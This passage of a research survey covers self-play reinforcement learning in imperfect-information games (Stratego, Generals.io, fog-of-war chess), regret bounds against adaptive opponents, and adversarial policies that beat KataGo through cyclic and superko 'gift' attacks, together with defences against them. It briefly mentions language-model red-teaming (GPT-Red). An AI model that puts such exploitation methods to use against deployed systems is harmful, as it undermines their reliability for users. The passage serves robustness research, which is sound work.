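Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) follows this procedure with a logarithmic penalty. *Physics Today*, in Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, describes its three steps: transform the game by adding a reference policy, find a solution of the transformed game, and use that solution to update the transformation. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the transformed reward, here with ρ for the reference policies and α for the strength of the pull:

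r₁′ = r₁ − α log[π₁(a₁)/ρ₁(a₁)] + α log[π₂(a₂)/ρ₂(a₂)]

A player loses reward for taking an action it now plays more often than its reference policy would, and the opponent gains the same amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

Samuel Sokota and others introduced a related method, magnetic mirror descent (MMD), in 2023. Its update rule is

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of { E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ) },

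where A is an action drawn from π, q(A) is its estimated value, and KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. The first term favours actions with high values. The second keeps the policy near a reference ρ, called the magnet, and the third keeps it near the previous policy. Suppose the convoy and the ambusher are both tossing coins, so that north is worth 5 to the convoy and south 3. Maximising the first term alone would send the convoy north every time. A uniform magnet with α = 1 would limit the probability of north to 88%, and adding the third term with η = 0.1 limits it to 54.5% after the first step. When the numbers of states and actions were small enough for a table, MMD performed about as well as CFR.

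### Do specialised methods beat ordinary policy gradients?

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that common policy-gradient methods already contain counterparts of all three terms in the MMD rule. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for example, maximises expected reward, usually with an entropy bonus that rewards randomness, and limits how far one update can change the policy. Yet papers on games with hidden information mostly used PPO as a weak baseline. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that researchers had tuned it badly, partly because it needs a larger entropy bonus in these games than in most single-agent problems.

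Testing this required a better measure than most researchers had. Exact exploitability was publicly available mainly for tiny games, and head-to-head results in larger games can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute exact exploitability within two minutes for five games with between 6 and 27 million information states. One is liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and 3 × 3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell chooses again in two of these versions and loses the turn in the other two.

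They compared seven algorithms. For each algorithm in each game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each. The 7,000 training runs lasted 10 million steps each and took more than 345,000 hours of processor time in total.

| Algorithm | Approach | Exploitability compared with the generic policy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| NFSP | Fictitious play | Similar in a few cases, usually worse |
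| PSRO | Double oracle | Poor in three games; exact equilibria in some runs of one Hex game |
| ESCHER | CFR | Much worse in all five games |
| R-NaD | Specialised regularised policy gradient | Similar in a few cases, usually worse |
| MMD, PPO, PPG | Generic policy gradients | Best overall, and roughly equal to one another |

None of the first four outperformed the generic methods. Direct matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

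The study is limited because four of its five games are similar and the team tested only one version each of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, although dozens of variants exist. Preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps, so longer training might change their ranking. The team had also predicted the outcome before tuning the competing methods, and for that reason it published all its settings and results. Rudolph and colleagues state that they do not consider their hypothesis established.

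The result also doesn't support plain self-play, because all three winning methods used an entropy bonus or an equivalent penalty. These terms provide the kind of pull that stops the convoy and the ambusher from spiralling outwards. Theory explains why they help, and the experiments suggest that many of the additional components may be unnecessary.

### From leagues to a single learner

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes most large game-playing systems as two nested loops. The inner loop improves one policy against a pool of opponents, and the outer loop determines which opponents are in the pool. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, had an elaborate outer loop called a league. The league's main agents trained against one another and against past versions. Main exploiters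 looked for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters looked for them in the whole population. AlphaStar also learned from records of human games, and it reached Grandmaster, the top tier of the game's ranking.

DeepMind's next large system of this kind, DeepNash, learned the board wargame Stratego in 2022 with R-NaD, without human games or the league. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces, including a flag that the opponent must capture, and a piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an estimate of 10⁵³⁵ possible game states. DeepNash was strong, but not clearly better than the best people. According to Google DeepMind (2022), it reached an all-time top-three ranking among human experts on Gravon, the largest online Stratego platform.

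### Stratego on a small budget

Ataraxos, the Stratego program described in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025), far surpassed DeepNash with training that cost a few thousand dollars. It learned by self-play with a regularised policy gradient of the MMD type, without a league. *Nature* published the work in September 2026 as *Scalable decision-making for games of imperfect information*.

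InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that Ataraxos trained by playing 163 million games against itself, about one thirty-fourth as many as DeepNash. To avoid cycles, it made large changes to its policy after early games and more cautious ones later. Training used 16 graphics processors (GPUs) for a week, plus four for four days to train a second network. That is about 3,100 GPU-hours, or about $6,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which fits the stated cost.

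The second network makes it possible to search during play. A chess program can look ahead from the position on the board, but in Stratego the identities of the opponent's pieces are hidden. The second network estimates them, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Ataraxos draws plausible arrangements from these estimates, simulates the consequences of candidate moves, and uses the results to choose one.

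Hidden information makes such searches risky. In Kuhn poker, bluffing with the jack is profitable only if the player also bets with the king often enough, so a search that considered the jack alone could upset the balance between the two. A Stratego program has the same problem with each of its pieces that the opponent has not identified. This is one reason the DeepNash team did not use search.

Ataraxos then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1, according to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*. Top players rarely win by such margins, since success at that level requires taking risks. Niemeijer knew the program's strategy was fixed, so he could look for a weakness and use it again in later games. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program.

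InternetUA also reports that Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against challengers at the 2025 world championship. The team used the same architecture to beat three world champions at Barrage, a Stratego variant, and the best existing programs at the Chinese card game dou dizhu, so the method works under more than one set of rules.

### Fog-of-war chess

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents Obscuro, the first superhuman program for this game. It was significantly stronger than the best earlier program and the world's best human players.

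Obscuro's main advance is a search method that does not need a list of every position consistent with what both players publicly know. Earlier search methods for poker start from such a list, which is manageable in Texas hold'em because each player has at most 1,326 possible starting hands. In fog-of-war chess, the players share so little public knowledge that the list would be enormous. Zhang and Sandholm describe fog-of-war chess as the largest turn-based zero-sum game, by amount of hidden information, in which a program has reached superhuman strength. Stratego, with 40 concealed pieces on each side, has probably taken that place since.

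### Generals.io with nothing but wins and losses

Generals.io is an online real-time strategy game on a grid of up to 23 × 23 cells. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the other's. Players see only the cells they own and the neighbouring ones, though a public scoreboard shows each side's total land and army. Both players move at the same time, twice a second. A player can send an army around the opponent through cells the opponent can't see, or spend 40 to 50 units on a castle, which weakens the player for a while but produces new units.

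Straka and colleagues tested whether an agent could master such a game without an outer loop. Their agent trained with PPO and an entropy bonus, always against its own current policy. Its only rewards were +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and its self-play games averaged about 730 turns. Training took seven days on four GPUs.

An untrained policy almost never finds the enemy general on a full-sized map, so it would almost never receive a reward. Training therefore began with the generals two to six cells apart, and the distance increased in five stages. The agent also learned from only the quarter of its moves whose results differed most from expectations, which doubled the number of training rounds completed in a fixed time.

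In matches, the agent used a moving average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand training rounds. After the first few thousand rounds, this average was consistently stronger than the latest network, by 65 Elo points on average. (A 65-point lead in this rating system means winning about 59% of games.) Straka and colleagues suggest that the average retains behaviour against opponents that the latest network no longer meets. Fictitious play averages over the past for the same reason, but averaging parameters differs from averaging policies and has no comparable proof.

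The agent has no separate network for estimating hidden information, but it appears to have learned to do something similar. After first contact, but before the agent had seen the enemy general, the attention of one network component peaked on the 3 × 3 block of cells containing the general on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. This doesn't prove that the agent used the information to choose its moves.

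The agent then played one-on-one games on the public ladder for two months with its parameters fixed. It ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, including about 70% of those against the highest-rated human players. It won 189 games and lost 67 against one of the two strongest human players, and won 32 and lost 18 against the other. The second result is much less certain, since the one-sided 95% lower bound on that win rate is only 51%.

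### The disagreement over reward shaping

An earlier agent for the same game needed more help. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) first trained the agent to imitate play from 16,320 human games, then used self-play against a pool of its three most recent predecessors. They also added intermediate rewards. The agent reached the top 25 on the ladder but won only about 10% of its games against the top five players.

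Their intermediate rewards came from a potential φ(s), a weighted sum of the agent's advantages in land, army and castles. At each step the agent received an additional γφ(s′) − φ(s), so it gained reward when its position improved and lost reward when its position got worse. This differs from paying points for captured land. When we add up the discounted extra rewards over a game, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and almost everything cancels:

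Σ γᵗ [ γφ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ) ] = −φ(s₀),

provided that the potential counts as zero once the game is over. The total depends only on the starting position. It is the same for every policy of either player, so best responses and equilibria stay where they were. Shaping of this kind can change how quickly an agent learns, and which of several strategies it learns first, but it doesn't change which policies are best.

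Straka and Schmid found that self-play without shaping converged to an overly aggressive strategy. The agent mostly gathered its army and attacked, which experienced players could defend against. The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. The 2026 agent had no shaping but still became the strongest player on the ladder. It beat the 2025 agent 22–1, and a connection failure caused the one loss.

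The two papers' measurements differ less than their conclusions. Straka and colleagues compared shaped and unshaped training using four single-GPU runs of each. After 24 hours the shaped runs led by 150 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 70% of games, which is almost the same as in 2025. After 48 hours the lead had shrunk to 90 points, and the best unshaped run was ahead of two of the four shaped ones. The final agent trained on about ten times as much experience as these runs.

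Agents may therefore abandon the aggressive strategy of 2025 with enough self-play training. The evidence is incomplete, since the shaped runs were still ahead when the comparison ended and nobody has trained a shaped agent for as long as the final agent. Starting with the generals close together also partly replaced shaping, because it made early wins and losses frequent. The 2026 result shows that an agent can reach superhuman strength in this game without intermediate rewards, but shaping still looks like the better choice for a developer with one GPU and two days.

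### What a match record proves

An agent's match record covers only the opponents it has met, but its exploitability depends on the worst opponent it could meet. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent's exploitability is at least as large as any single opponent's average winnings against it. A losing record against one opponent therefore proves that the agent is exploitable, but a winning record puts no upper limit on its exploitability. Littman's Q-learning soccer players beat a random player almost every time but never beat their challengers.

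Long records against strong players are better evidence than this example suggests, because such players look for weaknesses. Niemeijer had three weeks to study a program he knew would not change. The best Generals.io player won 67 of 256 games against the agent. If either program had a flaw that an expert could find and repeatedly exploit within that many games, the expert would probably have done much better.

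But a learning program can play far more than 20 or 256 games. Ataraxos needed 163 million games to learn Stratego, and Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* reports that its agent trained for 260 billion time steps. An opponent trained for that long against one frozen policy could find weaknesses that no person would discover by playing. Human experts also tend to play in similar ways, so a thousand games against them may leave many kinds of position untested.

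Games as large as Stratego are too big for the exact calculations that Rudolph and colleagues used. Researchers can instead use Littman's test, which trains a challenger against the frozen agent. If the challenger wins, its average winnings are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If it loses, the agent may be sound, or the challenger may have trained too little or in the wrong way. Challengers trained this way have beaten superhuman Go programs.

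## How can an agent that beats the best humans lose to a weak opponent?

An adversarial policy is an attacker trained to beat one frozen agent, called the victim, as in Littman's soccer test. The attacker learns a best response to the victim by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its reward depends only on games against the victim, so it need not become good at the game in general.

Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 with simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by self-play. The attackers could often win just by causing small changes in the victim's movements. But the robots performed below human level, so it was unclear whether much stronger agents would have similar weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go-playing program.

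In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

### An attacker for KataGo

KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a tree search that uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined. Without search, the network plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human. It learned by self-play, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor.

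The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training and play, it could also run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not see the network's parameters. This is called gray-box access. A self-play program normally searches ahead by assuming that its opponent chooses moves as it does. The attacker instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started from a random network and would have lost every game against the full program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. As it started to win, they moved it on to later versions, and then let KataGo search more.

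Wang and colleagues trained their first attacker with only 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After they prevented KataGo from passing whenever a pass could change the result, this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, with about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It also beat the unpatched version:

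| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The attacker used only 600 visits per move. Its win rate against 10 million visits is imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 84%. But 10 million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so few users could search this much anyway.

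If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the attacker's average return at 4,096 visits was 0.946. Assuming both sides played each colour equally often, this is a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability, which cannot exceed 1. KataGo is one of the strongest Go programs in the world, but it did almost as badly against this attacker as a program that loses every game.

The attacker that beats KataGo is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and when Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and was ranked at around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. A program that was better at Go than KataGo would also have beaten it, so the attacker's poor results against humans are evidence that it exploits a particular weakness in KataGo. The public games were an imperfect test because the attacker predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's.

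### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second attacker wins by what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic attack. It places a small group of stones that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring, fills its liberties and captures it, which wins the game.

In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker began the small inner group at move 20 and started to encircle the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

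David Wu, KataGo's creator, gave a probable explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer combines information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass partial counts from stone to stone. At one stone, for example, it may take a count of three liberties from the east, add one for that stone and pass a count of four to the west. This works if the group has ends. In a ring, the same count can travel round and return as if it came from new stones, so the network counts some liberties two or three times and overestimates how safe the group is.

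Wu found that editing the position to break the ring usually removes the misjudgement, even if the inner group remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues made similar edits by swapping the colour of a single stone, which greatly changed KataGo's evaluation but left the liberties and the best next move unchanged. The exact counting error is still a hypothesis, but the ring clearly causes the misjudgement.

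### From one program to others, and to people

The attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, without any further training. These rates are low, but a beginner should never beat such programs, and the attacker was still predicting their moves as if they were KataGo's.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Without computer help during play, he won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the team. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the closed-source Chinese program FineArt.

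Pelrine, an amateur who knew the trick, even won after giving the KataGo bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received two extra stones when he played three games against KataGo in July 2026. He lost the first and won the next two (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), the two stones were worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move while Shin had five hours per game. The versions and conditions differed, so the two handicaps are not directly comparable.

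### Why self-play did not find the weakness

Self-play improves an agent's average result over the positions that occur in its own games. Let f be the share of games that a large ring decides. The agent's overall chance of winning is

W = (1 − f) × W_other + f × W_ring,

where W_ring is its chance of winning the games with such a ring and W_other its chance in the rest. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu estimated that f is probably below 0.1% in natural play. If KataGo lost all of these games instead of half, its overall win rate would drop by at most 0.05 percentage points, or about a third of an Elo point. Training has little reason to correct such a small loss, especially if the correction uses network capacity that would help more elsewhere.

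The attacker wins by raising f. Once it can produce a ring in nearly every game, W is close to W_ring, and KataGo's skill in other positions hardly matters. The same calculation applies to other agents that train on games they generate themselves, including air-combat agents.

Self-play is also poor at revealing that W_ring is low. A copy of KataGo has the same blind spot, so its evaluation misses the chance to capture its opponent's ring and gives it no incentive to try. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2025) suggests that training against a single opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration in this way.

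KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the attacker, which beats KataGo. This cycle was unexpected, because idealised forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, and Wojciech Czarnecki and others had argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as players improve. (In a transitive game, a player who beats B also beats everyone whom B beats.) The cycle does not contradict the convergence proofs, because they require the agent to learn good responses everywhere the opponent could lead it, and no program can visit more than a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10¹⁷² positions.

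### Three defences

Perfect play in Go is out of reach, so every existing program can be beaten by some policy. Tseng and colleagues therefore set more modest standards. A robust program should not lose through mistakes that people could easily avoid, and an attacker should need a lot of compute to beat it reliably. They tested three defences by training new attackers against each one.

| Defence | What it stopped | What beat it |
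|---|---|---|
| Training from hand-picked ring positions | The original attacker | Retrained cyclic attackers and the "gift" attack |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Nearly all attacks from earlier rounds | New cyclic attackers |
| A vision transformer instead of a convolutional network | Most games by the original attacker | A retrained cyclic attacker |

Wu had introduced the first defence himself by having KataGo train on positions with rings. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games started from such positions, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at just 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

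KataGo's December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of this training. Another retrained attacker beat it in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wu added positions from those games to the training data. Tseng and colleagues responded with an attacker that builds a larger, oblong ring. It won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

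A different kind of attack, called the "gift" attack, also beat the December 2023 network. Its training started from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to use rings, to encourage variety. The new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% as much compute as training KataGo. In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it would normally capture one back. But the attacker arranges the stones so that the recapture would recreate an earlier board position, which Go's superko rule forbids. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life.

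Wu reported in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that KataGo's predictions in the gift positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. The network had probably learned to ignore the rule, because it almost never affects the best move and similar shapes are usually harmless in ordinary games. Extra search corrects this mistake more easily than the misjudgement of rings, because the mistake becomes visible after only two or three moves.

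The second defence was meant to cover many attacks. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained the victim until its results against the latest attacker stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved victim. The victim played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. The final victim lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained against. But the last attacker, which it had not trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much compute as the victim.

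Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the victim's compute, won 81% of games when KataGo searched with 512 visits but only 4% when it searched with 4,096. So the defence did help against an attacker trained with so little compute when KataGo could search more. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the final victim lost about two-thirds of its games against the network its training had started from.

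For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program from scratch using a vision transformer, a network in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. At 32,768 visits per move, the program played at roughly the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78%, even though the program now used 65,536 visits.

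Training against a known attack usually works and takes little compute. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. The attacker still has the advantage because it needs only one weakness that the victim has not yet corrected.

### Network, training data or search?

The vision-transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the weakness, but it tells us less about very strong programs because the transformer program was only about as good as the best humans. The choice of network may still affect how serious the weakness is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games of the original attacker, the mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. This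 is one of the better results for a change of architecture, but an attacker in a recorded game cannot adapt to a new defence. KataGo's own retrained networks also did well against the original attacker, but less well against a new one trained later.

The same experiment suggests that self-play is not essential to the problem either. Ju and colleagues trained both of their full-board networks to imitate a million games between strong humans, and the purely convolutional one was still highly vulnerable. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness with both kinds of training.

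Wu's experience supports this explanation. He added ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of games, and within two months KataGo's evaluations of many such positions had changed dramatically. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, he explained that this was not enough because rings vary in size, liberties, whether the inner group is alive and many other respects, and the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces a great many of them. What KataGo learns from those fights does not seem to carry over to rings, and each new attacker finds one of the many kinds of ring that KataGo still misjudges.

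In the nine-round experiment, victims continued to beat attackers from all previous rounds, and their training data still included the old games. They lost to variations they had not seen. These results don't fit another possible explanation, that victims forget old defences as they learn new ones, as in rock-paper-scissors.

More search reduces these losses but does not eliminate them. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an attacker trained against deeper search learns to set its traps further in advance. When the attacker beat KataGo with more search, KataGo's decisive mistake came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 with less search. Wang and colleagues also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at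 a million visits per move, and it chose a losing move in all five. The network guides which moves the search examines, so the search can take a very long time to reveal that the network is wrong about a whole type of position.

The main cause therefore seems to be a lack of training examples. The network's structure affects how well it generalises from the examples it has, and search can correct only some of the remaining errors. A lack of examples would also explain the gift attack, which does not involve rings and depends on a rule that rarely matters in normal games.

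### More varied training

Tseng and colleagues propose more efficient ways to generate many different attacks, and training methods that generalise better from each one. They also mention equilibrium-seeking methods, such as PSRO and the one behind DeepNash, which might discover these weaknesses during training. *GARIP* (2026) tested related methods by training a new attacker against each finished policy. It found that a moving reference policy made agents harder to exploit in games where plain self-play cycles through strategies, but plain self-play was the hardest to exploit in a game where it did not cycle. These games were much smaller than full-board Go.

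*GPT-Red* (2026) gives some evidence on attacker variety from language models. It describes training in which one model learns to attack others while they learn to resist. The defenders became more robust even to attacks they had not trained on. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender, and training against several defenders at once produced more diverse attacks. KataGo's attackers also tended to specialise, since each trained against a single line of networks and settled on one trick. Nobody has yet shown that more diverse attackers would make a Go program robust to a newly trained attacker.

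### Is the attacker's access realistic?

Some readers objected that the attacker had an unfair advantage. One commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagined querying a perfect simulator of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning strategy. The commenter wrote that it would be debatable whether the person using that strategy had really beaten Carlsen.

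The comparison is fair when it comes to skill but weaker when it comes to security, because anyone can download KataGo and run it as often as they like, whereas nobody can copy Carlsen. An attacker also doesn't need access to every program they attack. Pelrine learned from game records, and players have beaten the closed-source FineArt with a method found by attacking the open-source KataGo.

Access did matter for finding the weakness. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited it in this way. Keeping a program secret could therefore delay the discovery of its flaws, but secrecy offers less protection if a similar program is public.

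The assumption that the victim never changes is more restrictive. Carlsen would presumably stop falling for a trick after losing to it a few times, but a network that is no longer being trained can lose to it indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the victim while attackers are still looking for a weakness, but did not test this.

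## What happens when an opponent studies or misleads an agent that keeps learning?

A Go program that has stopped learning can lose to the same trick indefinitely. An agent that keeps learning during the contest can correct a weakness after a few defeats, but its opponent influences the data it learns from and may behave in a certain way only to teach it a bad habit. Some learning algorithms have guarantees that hold however the opponent behaves, though these guarantees are weaker than they sound.

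### Keeping regret low

External regret is the full name of the regret behind counterfactual regret minimisation, which compares a learner with the best single action in hindsight. The multiplicative weights algorithm keeps it low against any sequence of rewards. The algorithm adds up what each action would have earned so far, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and chooses action a with probability

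pₜ(a) = exp(η Gₜ₋₁(a)) / Σ exp(η Gₜ₋₁(b)), with the sum over all actions b.

Here Gₜ₋₁(a) is action a's total before round t, and η is a learning rate. If η is 0.5 and the ambusher waits in the south for the first ten trips, the convoy's probability of going north rises from 50% to 62% after one trip and to 99% after ten.

The proof follows the sum of the weights exp(ηG). With k actions, the sum starts at k. After T rounds it is at least exp(ηG∗), where G∗ is the best action's total. In each round, the sum grows by a factor of at most exp(ηg + η²/8), where g is the learner's expected reward in that round. If G is the learner's expected total, then ηG∗ ≤ ln k + ηG + η²T/8, and therefore

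G∗ − G ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η to √(8 ln k / T) makes the right-hand side √(T ln k / 2). In the convoy game, where rewards go up to 10, the bound is about 5.9√T, so the regret per trip is at most 0.59 over 100 trips and 0.059 over 10,000. Wherever the ambusher has waited, one of the two roads would have earned an average of at least 3.75, the minimax value. In the long run the learner therefore earns at least about that much per trip, and more if the ambusher has a habit.

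An agent that sees only the reward of the action it took can use a variant of multiplicative weights called Exp3, which divides each observed reward by the probability of having chosen that action. If the agent takes an action with probability 0.2 and earns 0.6, it records 3 for that action. It records 0 for the action when it chooses something else, so the average is 0.6, the correct value. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a regret bound of √(7Tk ln k) for Exp3. This also grows with √T, but with two actions it is about five times as large as the bound for multiplicative weights.

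### What the opponent would have done instead

External regret assumes that the opponent would have made the same moves if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a convoy with a cargo worth 10 passes through a village on every trip and can pay a toll of 2 or refuse. The villagers open the road if the convoy paid on its previous trip. Otherwise they close it, and the cargo earns nothing. Ignoring the first trip, the constant rules "always pay" and "always refuse" compare as follows.

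| Convoy's rule | Earnings per trip | External regret per trip | Policy regret per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Always pay | 8 | 2 | 0 |

On any given day, refusing leaves the convoy 2 better off than paying, whether the road is open or closed, so its external regret relative to always refusing is 2 for every toll it pays. To keep this regret low, it must refuse on almost every trip, which keeps the road closed and its earnings close to zero. Arora and colleagues point out that an algorithm can achieve low regret by making the alternatives look bad rather than by choosing well.

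They propose policy regret as a replacement. Let fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t, which may depend on everything the agent has done. The two kinds of regret are

external regret = max over a of E[ Σ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) ] − E[ Σ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

policy regret = max over a of Σ fₜ(a, …, a) − E[ Σ fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ].

Policy regret compares the agent with one that chose a from the beginning and faced the opponent's reactions to that choice. It equals external regret if the opponent ignores the agent's past actions. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) notes that external regret doesn't account for the opponent's reactions even when the opponent remembers only the recent past, as the villagers do.

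No algorithm can keep policy regret low against an opponent with unlimited memory. Suppose a gang has enough men to guard both roads and works out which one the convoy is more likely to take on its first trip. If the convoy takes that road, the gang guards both roads forever. Otherwise, the gang goes home. At least half the time, the convoy earns nothing after the first trip, whatever it learns. Its policy regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of trips, but its external regret after the first trip is zero because both roads are equally useless.

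If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the agent can learn by repeating each action for a block of rounds and passing the average reward to an ordinary algorithm such as Exp3. In the toll example, a block of ten refusals earns an average of 1 if the road was open at the start and 0 if it was closed. A block of ten payments earns an average of 8 if the road was open and 7 if it was closed. Paying now looks better because most rounds in each block reflect the villagers' response to that block's action. Longer blocks measure this response more accurately but leave fewer chances to learn. Arora and colleagues show that the best compromise is a block length of roughly T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

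For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) cites a later proof by Ofer Dekel and others that T^(2/3) is also a lower bound for this kind of problem. The benchmark is still modest because it includes only constant actions. The earlier ambusher always waits on the road the convoy used last, so a convoy that kept to one road would earn nothing. It would still have no policy regret by this measure, although alternating would earn 8 per trip.

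### Changing rewards and changing transitions

In a problem with many steps, an opponent can change the rewards, the transitions or both. Learning is manageable when only the rewards change. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) studies an agent that knows the transition probabilities and learns each reward function only after acting. The agent runs a separate copy of the multiplicative weights algorithm in each state, using the Q-values of that state's actions under the current policy. This avoids treating every deterministic policy as a separate action, which is usually impractical because there are far too many policies. Over T steps, the regret per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the bound does not depend on the number of states.

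This works because the difference in average reward between two policies is a weighted sum of differences in Q-values. The weights are the shares of time that the better policy spends in each state. With fixed transitions, these shares do not change, so low regret in every state adds up to low regret overall. If an opponent changes the transitions, the same policy may visit quite different states from one episode to the next, and low regret in every state no longer guarantees low regret overall.

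The agent doesn't need to know the transitions in advance, as long as they stay fixed. Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, give an algorithm whose regret over T episodes is H√(SAT), up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This is the first bound to match the known lower bound, and it holds even if the agent sees only the rewards it receives. However, the opponent must choose all the reward functions in advance, so it cannot respond to what the agent does.

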